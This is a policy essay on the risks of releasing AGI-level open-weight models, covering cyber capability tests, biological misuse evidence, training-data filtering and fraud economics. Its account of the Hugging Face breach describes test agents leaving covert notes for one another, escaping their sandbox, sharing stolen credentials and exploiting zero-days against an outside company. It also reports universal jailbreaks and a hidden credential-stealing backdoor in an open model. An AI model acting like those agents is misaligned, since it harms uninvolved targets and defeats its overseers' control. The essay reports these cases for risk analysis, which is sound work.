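States would still be able to run very unequal numbers of copies. If one state had a million B300s and ten small states had 10,000 each, the ten could run about 375,000 copies between them, up from none before the release. That would be a large gain for running public services, checking software for flaws and testing the leader's claims about its model. But in a contest to develop the next weapon or the next model, the ten would have only a tenth as many copies as the leader, even if they pooled all their chips.

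The leading developer could also keep sole control of the best model by publishing each model only after its successor was working internally. If the successor sped up the developer's own research, outsiders could fall further behind with every release.

Public weights would replace a monopoly over AGI-level models with control by a small group of large chip owners, each of which might have a better private model. This is a great improvement for a country that mainly fears losing access. It does much less for people who fear a coup by the leaders of the largest AI project, because they would need to know what that project runs internally. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want outsiders to have oversight of this internal use, but a developer can publish an older model without allowing it.

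## Cyberattack and cyber defence with public models

A state can use a downloaded AGI-level model to search its own networks for weaknesses, and a gang that wants to break into those networks can use the model to do the same. Cyberattack is one of the easier kinds of misuse to study, because testers can build a network, have a model attack it and see how far it gets. Public models have improved quickly on such tests but still trail the best closed ones. It is much harder to tell whether attackers or defenders would gain more from a release.

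### What an attack needs

An attacker has to choose a target, get in through a software flaw or a stolen password, move from the first machine to the valuable ones, and then make money or do damage. To get in through a flaw, someone has to find it and write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to make the software do what the attacker wants. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about.

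Language models shorten the technical parts of a cyberattack. They read code quickly, write and test exploits, and can work through a long series of steps without a person typing each command. They help less with the rest of the crime. A ransomware gang, which locks a victim's files and demands payment, still has to collect the money, launder it and avoid arrest. If technical work made up half the cost of such a crime, models could at most halve the cost of each attempt, though the gang could make far more attempts with the same few skilled people.

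### Open and closed models on the same tasks

In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first public comparison of open-weight and closed models on cyber tasks. AISI gave each model 70 short tasks that test skills such as finding flaws, breaking encryption or working out what a program does without its source code. Eighteen of the tasks suited a technical person with little security experience, and the eight hardest usually take someone with ten or more years in the field. Each model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. AISI then estimated how far open-weight models lagged by matching them to closed models with about the same success rate.

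In AISI's shorter cyber tests, GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On longer simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 only matched Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older, so AISI estimates that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months. In its internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025, the gap was six to ten months. CAISI, using different tests, also found GLM-5.2's cyber ability similar to that of Opus 4.6.

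AISI warns against extending this trend. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability AISI had seen, and AISI writes that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat them. On ExploitBench, a test of exploit writing, CAISI measured 57 per cent for Mythos Preview, 41 for GPT-5.5 and 21 for GLM-5.2. In the joint British and American test that followed, Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24. K3 is only a month newer than GLM-5.2, so this is fast progress, but most of the gap to Mythos Preview remains.

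Scores also depend on the software around a model. AISI did not tune its setup for the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. Tuning can have a large effect. Tencent (2026) put GLM-5.1, an older Z.ai model, inside a system that divides the work among several agents and has a reviewer check the results. Tencent, which was testing its own product, reports that the system solved 84 per cent of the tasks in CyberGym, where a model has to trigger a known flaw. Z.ai had published a score of 69 per cent for the same model in an ordinary coding agent. Anyone who holds the weights can build a similar system, for attack or for defence.

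### Attacks on simulated networks

AISI tests whole attacks on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with built-in weaknesses. The range it used for both GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 has about 20 machines and involves 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether the model lacked the skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the AI testing company Irregular, likewise found the model strongest on short, bounded tasks.

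Four closed models have completed the whole attack. The best two succeeded in six and seven out of ten attempts, compared with one in ten for K3.

Real networks are usually harder to attack than these test ranges. The ranges have no active defenders or defensive tools, models aren't penalised for setting off alarms, and the designers have built in a complete attack path. The model also starts with access to the network. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can autonomously attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. Many small businesses fit that description, though probably few banks do.

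For small targets, the price of an attack matters as much as the attacker's skill. At the developers' list prices, AISI estimates that a 100-million-token run on a cyber range costs about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. If a run with a model like K3 cost $100 and one in ten succeeded, a successful attack would cost $1,000 on average, compared with $2,000 for 20 hours of an expert's time at $100 an hour. The saving is modest, but an attacker who could never hire hundreds of experts could start hundreds of runs in one evening.

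### What GLM-5.2 refuses

Even with its safeguards in place, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks (biology with both peaceful and harmful uses) in tests by the non-profit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber tests on it. SaferAI judged GLM-5.2 to be only a few months behind Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in ability, though SaferAI's cyber results for Opus were incomplete.

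CAISI got a more mixed result when it tested GLM-5.2. The model refused most of the thirty cyber requests that openly stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, even when CAISI added publicly known tricks for getting round refusals. It refused none of the ten exploit-writing tasks that stated no such purpose. The wording of the tasks most likely explains the difference from SaferAI's result. An attacker can leave out the motive, and the request then looks the same as one from someone testing their own software.

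Safeguards on closed models can also be bypassed. The Next Web reports that the non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks (tricks that work on almost any request) in Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its AI agents' hacking ability with its usual safeguards reduced when the agents broke into Hugging Face, though nobody had told them to attack outside targets.

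OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the trouble to May, two months earlier, when agents that were supposed to work alone began leaving notes for one another on an internal server that supplied them with software packages. By 26 May some had used the server to reach the internet, and an OpenAI team noticed around then. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. The agents overloaded the server on 4 July. OpenAI revoked their credentials, blocked the routes it knew about and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. Its leaders had not grasped what the notes meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that these were among several warning signs OpenAI missed.

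The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them. Agents stuck on those tasks got out again on 8 July and guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers. On 10 July one of them found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials exposed in a public dataset and shared them with the rest. On 11 July agents combined the credentials with zero-days in Hugging Face's data processing and began running their own commands on its servers. According to OpenAI's technical report, they went from controlling part of one machine to having administrator access across several clusters in under 13 hours. They ran code in 41 places on Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

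Most of the work came from an experimental model that OpenAI never meant to release. But agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was already selling with safeguards, reproduced one of the exploits.

The attack did little damage. According to the company's timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), Hugging Face found no tampering with public models, and the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets that seemed to be connected with the tests. A Hugging Face employee who worked on the investigation told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Most of the agents already had the right answers to their tasks but kept going on the mistaken assumption that the grader would also check how they had got them. An extortionist with the same access would have had a motive to do more harm.

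Hugging Face found the intrusion before OpenAI did. Its monitoring uses language models to pick out real threats from routine alerts. The company announced the breach on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July over separate activity inside its own network. The next day the two companies compared stolen credentials and realised they were investigating the same incident, and on 21 July OpenAI (2026) made its role public.

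To work out what the attackers had done, Hugging Face had to read a log of more than 17,000 actions. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the team first sent the log to leading closed models, but the providers' filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack code. Fortune identifies those models as Anthropic's. The team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept passwords and attack data inside the company. Hugging Face advises other companies to have a capable model checked and ready before an attack, but adds that its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

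ORF Middle East, a think tank, draws the broader conclusion that open models should be the foundation of cyber defence. Anthropic had approved only about 150 organisations to use the less restricted Mythos 5, and Hugging Face was not one of them. ORF argues that any such programme will leave out some of the next victims because nobody can list them in advance.

The breach is better evidence of what AI agents can do than any test on a simulated network, because Hugging Face is a real company with real defenders. It is weaker evidence of what public models can do, because the agents used an unusually large amount of computing on each task and pooled what they learned across separate tests. A small group with eight chips could run perhaps 30 copies of a model like K3, too few to work on that scale. OpenAI still expects many models from other developers, including open ones, to reach comparable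 ability soon.

### One flaw against every flaw

A model that finds software flaws is useful to both attackers and defenders. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that the security companies Graphistry and Semgrep found GLM-5.2 about as good as leading American models at discovering flaws and investigating incidents. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* gives the results of Semgrep's test, in which models looked for a common web flaw that lets one user open another user's records. On a measure that penalises both missed flaws and false alarms, GLM-5.2 scored 39 per cent, compared with 37 and 28 for two setups of Anthropic's Claude Code and 53 to 61 for Semgrep's purpose-built tool. A software maker can run such tools on a product before releasing it, when attackers have not yet seen it.

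Attackers and defenders are less evenly matched in repairing flaws, because an attacker needs only one flaw that still works, while defenders have to install every important fix on every machine. If each machine independently has a 1 per cent chance of missing a fix, an organisation with 20 machines has an 18 per cent chance that at least one is vulnerable. With 500 machines, the chance is over 99 per cent. Mistakes are also more serious for defenders. A failed exploit may waste a few dollars of computing, but a faulty fix can take down a hospital's records, so the hospital loses time testing fixes before installing them.

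Defenders can gain the advantage once an intruder is inside, because they then need to notice only one of many steps. If each of the 32 steps in AISI's range had a 10 per cent chance of setting off an alarm that someone acted on, only about 3 per cent of intruders would finish unnoticed. At 1 per cent per step, 72 per cent would. The ranges have no active defenders, so they leave out the stage at which a well-run organisation is strongest. An alarm also has to reach somebody in time. The Hugging Face agents did most of their damage over a weekend, and the company has since changed its system so that a serious alert reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

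### Just after a release

For any particular flaw, what matters is whether defenders install a fix before attackers can exploit it. Suppose a closed model finds a flaw on 1 January and the software's maker publishes a fix on 1 February. An open model that can find and exploit the same flaw appears four months after the closed one (1 May) or seven months after (1 August). In the last column, the closed model's weights leak on 1 January, so attackers have them from the start. The installation times are assumptions.

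| Owner | Installs the fix after | Exposed, 4-month lag | Exposed, 7-month lag | Exposed, no lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-staffed company | 2 weeks | Not at all | Not at all | 6 weeks |
| Hospital | 6 months | 3 months | Not at all | 7 months |
| Small firm | 12 months | 9 months | 6 months | 13 months |
| Owner of abandoned software | Never | Indefinitely | Indefinitely | Indefinitely |

A lag of a few months protects those who use the time to prepare. The well-staffed company is safe with either lag, the hospital only with the longer one, and the owner of abandoned software with neither. If an AGI-level model leaked on the day it was finished, everyone would be exposed for a while, including companies with the best security teams.

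The example favours defenders because it ignores what a fix reveals about the flaw. In ExploitBench, a model is given a vulnerable version of a browser engine and the patch that repairs it, and must write an exploit. Attackers are in the same position when a software maker publishes a fix. The strongest closed models gained full control in about half the cases, and K3 in none. Once a public model can do this reliably within a day, a company that takes two weeks to install fixes will be open to attack for most of that time after each fix is published. Apple has announced that it will speed up its patching because attackers may use AI to find flaws, according to ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*.

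Z.ai treated GLM-5.3's hacking ability as a reason for caution. In August it announced that it would delay publishing the weights by two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that vetted security partners took part in the tests. Two weeks might be enough time for the well-staffed company in the table to install the fixes it already has, but not enough for the hospital to install its own.

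### Several years later

Defenders' prospects improve with time, because a flaw is no use to anyone once the maker has removed it. If programmers add 100 serious flaws to a product each year and the maker fixes a fifth of all existing flaws each year, the number of flaws settles at 500. If better models let the maker fix four-fifths each year, it settles at 125. Attackers who search with the same model will tend to find flaws that the maker has already repaired. The best security argument for public weights is that they let every software maker, however small, search its products with the attackers' model before the attackers do.

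Two things could prevent this. Models also write a lot of new code, and if that quintupled the yearly number of new flaws, the stock in the example would be back above 500. Each new model may find flaws that the last one missed, starting another race between defenders fixing them and attackers exploiting them. As long as models improve every few months, defenders may never get through one dangerous early period before the next begins.

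Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, says that the systems that stopped one attack can fend off millions more, according to The Next Web. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos calls this overstated, because a ransomware crew can change its tactics in a week and a hospital takes longer to adapt. Delangue's claim is plausible for an organisation like his own, with engineers who can rebuild compromised machines within days, but Papadatos is right about most other organisations.

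### Hospitals, small firms and abandoned software

Being small used to give an organisation some protection from cyberattacks. A skilled criminal with 20 hours available would rather attack a company that could pay a large ransom. If an attack takes a few hundred dollars of computing and hardly any of the criminal's time, a dental practice becomes worth attacking too.

The practice can use the same model, but it has nobody to act on the results. A hospital may have a small security team, but it can't switch off a scanner during the day to install a fix, and it may have to wait for the scanner's manufacturer to approve the fix. Poorer countries have fewer security experts to call on. ORF gives the example of an attack on a hospital or payment system in Nairobi or Jakarta, whose defenders would have to rely on whatever tools are public.

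Hardware is less of an obstacle than expertise. GLM-5.2 has about 750 billion weights, so at one byte each it fits on an eight-chip server that rents for about $845 a day, at the price assumed earlier. A hospital could afford that for a week after an attack, but it would also need someone who could set up the model and knew what to ask it.

It would also need a clean copy, because someone may have altered the model before it was downloaded. Researchers at the security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented chip to hide a backdoor in one of Alibaba's open models, which then handed over a project's credentials whenever its input contained a trigger. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* describes this and reports advice from Microsoft and NVIDIA to check a cryptographic signature before trusting a model's behaviour.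 A tampered model would be especially dangerous in an investigation like Hugging Face's, where the logs contain stolen passwords.

Small firms can get much of the benefit without running a model. If they keep their email and accounts on a large company's cloud service, that company installs each fix for all its customers at once, which in effect moves the small firms to the top row of the table. Nothing similar is available for a factory controller whose maker went out of business ten years ago. An AGI-level model might write a fix for it if the owner still had the source code. Otherwise, the owner has to disconnect the machine or replace it.

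### Evidence that attackers were gaining more

These tests measure what models can do, and greater ability doesn't necessarily lead to more crime. If attackers were gaining more than defenders, the first sign would probably be a shorter time between the publication of a fix and the first attacks on the flaw it repairs. Attackers would have gained if that time fell from weeks to hours after an open release while organisations took as long as ever to install fixes.

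What happens afterwards matters more. A wave of attacks that faded within a few months would fit the idea of a dangerous early period followed by better defence. Losses that stayed high, or rose with each new open model, would count against it. Investigators should look at hospitals and small firms separately, because their losses could grow even while the average across all organisations fell.

The number of reported attacks is a poor measure because better monitoring also increases it. Ransoms paid and days of lost hospital service can be counted more reliably. Investigators would also have to show that attackers used public models, which is difficult from the victim's side. When Hugging Face was attacked, it suspected either a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open one, but the attacker was neither.

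Testers could get an earlier answer by putting active defenders into the ranges and giving both sides the same model. If intruders won more often as the shared model got stronger, that would be evidence against releasing an AGI-level model. The test would have to include networks like a hospital's, with old machines and slow repairs, as well as networks run by experts.

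## Biological misuse

The evidence on biological misuse comes from harmless laboratory work, written tests and expert opinion, because testers can't ask volunteers to make a biological weapon. In cybersecurity, by contrast, they can let a model attack a simulated network from start to finish. All of the biological evidence concerns models that are probably below AGI level.

### Four barriers

Starting an epidemic would require knowledge, hands-on laboratory skill, materials and the intent to do it. Few people have all four. Many virologists have the knowledge and skill, but hardly any want to kill people.

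A model lowers the knowledge barrier to biological misuse more directly than the barriers of skill and materials. It can help with skill, for instance by suggesting why an experiment failed, but it can't do the lab work by hand. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) warns against relying on lab inexperience for protection, because the simplest path to misuse requires only basic lab skills. An AGI-level model that could direct laboratory robots would lower the skill barrier further. Materials would remain a separate barrier because a supplier can refuse an order, however good the buyer's advice is.

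If an attacker has a one in ten chance of getting past each of the first three barriers, the chance of passing all three is one in a thousand. A model that removed the knowledge barrier would raise that chance to one in a hundred, and a model that also removed the skill barrier would raise it to one in ten.

Models don't create the intent to misuse biology, but some people and governments already have it. Some of the requests about pathogens that Anthropic blocked in 2026 appear to have come from state laboratories, according to a Greek summary on enikos.gr of a *New York Times* analysis.

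### A trial with 153 novices

The best evidence on hands-on skill comes from a randomised trial in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through five tasks that model how scientists make a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless. Half the participants could use the internet but not AI tools. The other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous exchanges. Everyone had a well-equipped laboratory and a list of goals, but no instructions for reaching them.

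Four of the 77 people with models (5.2 per cent) and five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 per cent) completed the three tasks that formed the core sequence. One person more or less in either group would have changed the comparison noticeably. The work was much harder than the researchers had expected; they had planned for success rates of 40 per cent with models and 19 per cent without. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

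Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have somewhat reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it. At 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group succeeded. For example, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of the internet group. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

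*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026), an analysis of the participants' transcripts by RAND and the non-profit SecureBio, found that the models had frequently given wrong advice, so inexperience was only part of the problem. Its chart shows the advice becoming more accurate between mid-2025 and 2026, which suggests that the trial understates what current models would add. However, a novice working alone would have had a harder time than the participants, who did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory and whose work was split into separate tasks. No comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to be public.

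### Known and novel weapons

Developers' own tests give some idea of how far models have come since then. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers weapons that already exist in some form, and a model reaches it if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make or obtain and then use one that could cause catastrophic damage. CB-2 covers novel weapons, and a model reaches it if it could replace the rare experts a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit.

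Anthropic treats Claude Mythos 5.1 as having CB-1 capabilities, although it says in the model's *System Card* (2026), published in September, that it can't be fully confident either way. On a test of practical virology questions, the model scored 58 per cent, while human experts averaged 22. Most biology experts who tried to plan a catastrophe with it said it would save an expert meaningful time, a rating of two out of four on Anthropic's scale. No expert has yet given an Anthropic model a four. The model made order-of-magnitude errors and presented guesses as figures. Anthropic observed that users who knew how to challenge it caught more of these mistakes, but a novice would probably have acted on them.

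Anthropic ran a more concrete test in April with an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. Biologists with doctorates had up to 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a difficult virus, on paper only. Graders checked each protocol for 18 errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail. Anthropic reports an average of 6.6 such errors with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.3 with Mythos Preview, a clear improvement. The best protocol had two, so none would have worked as written.

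In June, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 did not reach CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Anthropic added that a version without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. If anyone published the weights of such a model, any user could run it without safeguards.

Anthropic has also changed how it describes CB-2. In April the threshold referred to significant help for expert-backed teams in causing far more damage than COVID-19. The company conceded that, read very literally, this already described Mythos Preview and many other models. The September wording refers to replacing rare experts, which is a harder threshold to meet. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agrees that the model probably falls short of CB-2, but objects that the judgement may depend on fewer than ten experts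 and that Anthropic disclosed no independent check of it.

People might also design novel weapons with specialised models trained on genetic data. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used two such models to compose complete genomes, and 16 of the designs became working viruses that infect bacteria. A fairly small model can do this kind of work, so a chip shortage would limit its users much less than it limits people running Kimi K3. enikos.gr reports that Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, considers the effect of today's chatbots on biological risk "relatively limited" but expects models built for biology to change that.

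Open models may already be near the lower threshold. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with a basic technical background. If open models trail by four to eight months in biology, as they do on more general tests, they matched Opus 4 by about January 2026. This is more worrying because GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's dual-use biology tasks.

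### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss before release

A developer that publishes weights has to consider what the model could do after someone removes its refusals. OpenAI tried to estimate this before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They trained gpt-oss to comply with dangerous requests, which brought refusals close to zero without weakening the model. They then used OpenAI's best internal methods to make it as good as possible at biology and web search.

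The altered gpt-oss beat OpenAI's closed model o3 by one point on one of four biology tests and did worse on the other three. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold, which resembles CB-1. The altered model was generally the strongest open model, but not by much. On tests by SecureBio, it scored three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability without substantially advancing what was available. Their conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

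This is a far better test than counting how often the released version refuses. It probably overstates what gpt-oss added, because OpenAI did not give the rival open models the same training. But attackers will have the 2025 weights permanently, and they can apply methods that OpenAI did not have when it ran the test. Zhang quotes the AI researcher David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that such tests can reveal that a model is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe".

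OpenAI could point to several public models about as capable as gpt-oss, but the developer of the first open AGI-level model would have no comparable public model to point to.

### Safeguards meant to survive release

A developer can try to keep a model from learning dangerous material instead of training it to refuse dangerous requests. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, after removing documents related to biological threats from the training data. A keyword search flagged suspicious documents. In one version, the researchers removed everything it flagged, about 8 or 9 per cent of documents. In another, a small AI classifier rechecked some of the flagged documents for the last phase of training. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing used for training, and the models did no worse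 on unrelated subjects.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the models the material that had been filtered out of their training data. The models resisted this through 10,000 steps of further training (a step is one adjustment of the weights) on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. Earlier defences had usually failed within a few hundred steps.

Those earlier defences include tamper-resistant training, in which a developer alters a finished model so that later changes to its weights don't easily restore a dangerous ability. One such method, circuit breaking, scrambles the model's internal calculations when it processes dangerous material. It worked well at first, but further training, even on ordinary Wikipedia articles, quickly undid it. A company could therefore remove the protection by accident while adapting the model to its business.

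Filtering has limits too. The longest attack ran for only about 17 hours on two chips, and a determined attacker could continue for longer. O'Brien and colleagues think good training text would be harder to obtain than computing power, because the test questions and documents they used cost more than $200,000 to produce. A filtered model can also use dangerous information that someone supplies to it. Circuit breaking helps with this, but no combination of defences withstood further training combined with supplied text. Anyone who can find the text could also read it without a model, though an AGI-level model would understand it much better than a novice.

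Evidence from a larger model is less encouraging. OpenAI roughly halved the text from several biology datasets when training gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues found that this had no substantial effect on the model's biological ability. Their finding suggests that partial filtering achieves little, but it doesn't contradict the result from near-complete removal, because the remaining text still gives a model many chances to learn each fact. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights as the models in *Deep Ignorance*, and nobody knows whether an AGI-level model could work out the missing facts from the rest of biology.

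Thoroughly filtering the training data also makes a model less useful to doctors and vaccine researchers. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team at Google DeepMind investigates suspicious use of its models, says in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) that the information used to create a bioweapon is also used to create a vaccine. The developer of a closed model could filter the data and give trusted laboratories a separate database, but the publisher of open weights can't distinguish trusted users from others.

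### An estimate of expected deaths

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?* soon after the release of Claude Opus 4. He estimates that public models able to significantly help amateurs with biological misuse would cause around 100,000 deaths a year in expectation, compared with a world in which no such model is public and closed models have good safeguards.

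His estimate is roughly the added yearly chance of a pandemic multiplied by the number of deaths it would cause. He puts the deaths from COVID-19 at around 30 million and thinks such models would raise the chance of a similar pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%" a year. An increase of exactly 0.1% would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year. Reaching 100,000 would require an increase of about 0.33% or a pandemic deadlier than COVID-19.

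| Added chance per year | One extra pandemic every | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 10,000 years | 3,000 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 30,000 |
| 0.33% | 300 years | 100,000 |
| 1% | 100 years | 300,000 |

Nobody can measure which row is right. Even if the annual chance of an extra pandemic were 0.33 per cent, as Greenblatt estimates, there would be a 97 per cent chance of getting through ten years without one, so a decade without one would be only weak evidence against his estimate. He calls the estimate quite uncertain and says it depends heavily on the number of reasonably competent bioterrorists. If ten groups a year made a serious attempt, each would need only a 0.033 per cent chance of success to produce that annual risk.

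Greenblatt values the expected loss at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. He still thinks releasing such models would probably do more good than harm, because he expects it to help people prevent even larger dangers from AI.

### Would small incidents come first?

Past attacks give some reason to doubt such numbers. Astral Codex Ten notes that the median non-state attack on Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism incidents killed no one, and that the list omits plotters whom the police caught before they released anything. Even Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with plenty of money and trained scientists, failed in its attempts to use biological weapons. It turned to sarin, a nerve gas, and killed 13 people on Tokyo commuter trains in 1995. Sarin can't spread from one victim to the next, and most of the classic biological agents, such as anthrax and ricin, don't cause epidemics either.

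Astral Codex Ten argues that AI would make attackers twice as effective before it made them a thousand times as effective, so the first sign of danger would be something like a poisoned letter that killed two people instead of one. On this view, governments would then act long before anyone could wipe out a town.

There would be a warning only if someone attacked before AI had made attackers a thousand times more effective. If AI doubled their effectiveness every four months, this would take about 40 months. With an average of one serious attempt a year, the chance of at least one in that time would be 96 per cent. With one every ten years, it would be only 28 per cent. Astral Codex Ten calls the possible rarity of attacks the strongest counterargument to expecting a warning, but suggests that AI would also make attacks more frequent. The warning period would shrink if someone published or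 leaked an AGI-level model while other public models were far weaker, because attackers would gain several steps of improvement in a day.

The median also doesn't reflect the worst case. If 999 attacks killed nobody and one killed 30 million people, the median would be zero and the average 30,000. Astral Codex Ten's evidence is therefore useful for predicting the next attack but poor for estimating total deaths over a century. Greenblatt's estimate has the opposite weakness, since almost all of it comes from an event with no recorded precedent.

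A reader of Greenblatt's post objected that terrorists already ignore many cheap ways of doing enormous damage. Greenblatt agreed that the small number of potential bioterrorists reduces the risk substantially, but replied that a few slightly competent attempts would be enough to justify the low probabilities he uses. He also worries that one widely reported attack could inspire others, as mass shootings seem to do.

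Experts disagree about how soon this might happen. Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety told The Irish Times in September 2026 that his organisation expects a major disruption within a year, possibly a real bioweapon incident that affects a whole society. That forecast is hard to reconcile with Endy's view that chatbots have only a limited effect today.

### Defences outside the model

Once weights are public, the remaining defences have to work no matter what advice an attacker gets. The most promising is synthesis screening, in which companies that make DNA to order check each sequence against known dangers and verify the customer's identity. Screening makes it harder to obtain materials, which is the barrier that a model lowers least. Greenblatt thinks much better screening could eliminate most of the risk from models that help amateurs, but not from models that help experts develop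 new weapons.

Screening DNA orders works only if all suppliers do it and attackers can't disguise their orders. Anthropic tests whether its models can design DNA that would pass screening and still assemble into a pathogen. Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for one of ten pathogens, but the company doubts that its grading reflects what would work in a laboratory. Screening software will have to improve along with the models.

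In June 2026, scientists and AI company staff signed an open letter asking for tighter controls on synthetic DNA. The United States has since imposed new rules on ordering it, which drew "tempered praise" from biosecurity experts, according to a *Science* report listed in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. The same list includes a *Wired* article about Radical Numerics, a start-up whose model is meant to identify natural and AI-engineered pathogens without an internet connection. A clinic could run such a tool on its own computer, which is one way downloadable models help defenders.

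RAND recommends several layers of defence: restricting access, screening materials, detecting misuse, and deterring and responding to attacks. Publishing a model's weights makes defence depend more on screening and response.

Vaccines, treatments and early detection limit the damage from both natural outbreaks and attacks. The first Western approval of a COVID-19 vaccine tested in large trials came about eleven months after the virus's genome was published in 2020. AGI-level models might design a vaccine much faster, but people would still have to test it, manufacture billions of doses and deliver them, while an attacker needs no clinical trial. Countries would therefore do better to build factories and detection systems before model weights are released than after an outbreak.

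Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab to speed up work on medicines and vaccines and to prevent AI from helping anyone build a weapon. Hindustan Times reports that the lab has £100 million from the government and that OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million. On Greenblatt's figures, reducing the danger by 1 per cent would be worth $1 billion to $10 billion a year. Even if his estimate were ten times too high, a reduction of that size could cover the lab's funding within a few years.

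## Fraud, extremist use and AI agents without a supervisor

Fraud happens millions of times a year, and banks and police publish totals, whereas biological attacks are so rare that estimates of them rest largely on judgement. But it is still hard to tell how much fraud depends on AI, or how much an AGI-level model with public weights would add.

### The cost of an attempt

If a fraudster takes *A* dollars from each victim, succeeds with probability *p* and spends *c* dollars per attempt, the average profit per attempt is

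*pA* − *c*.

The fraudster breaks even when *p* = *c*/*A*, where *p* is the share of attempts that succeed, *c* is the cost of each attempt and *A* is the amount taken in each successful one. If *A* is $1,000, cutting the cost of an attempt from $2 to 2 cents lowers the break-even success rate from 0.2 per cent to 0.002 per cent.

At the small customer's price of $1.17 an hour used earlier, running one copy of Kimi K3 costs about two cents a minute, or about 27 cents for a 14-minute conversation.

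| Cost per attempt | Break-even rate, $1,000 taken | Break-even rate, $100 taken |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 50 |
| 27 cents | 1 in 3,700 | 1 in 370 |
| 2 cents | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 5,000 |

When each attempt costs little, scammers can profit from approaching people who would almost never fall for a scam, and from stealing small sums. But a gang using a model still has to pay for phone numbers, adverts, and people to receive and launder the money. If those people keep 40 per cent of it, the gang needs a success rate two-thirds higher to break even than if it kept everything. Success rates would fall if everyone received ten scam approaches a day, because people would stop answering strangers. A hundredfold drop in cost would therefore lead to much less than a hundred times as much theft.

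### Losses, and how much of them involves AI

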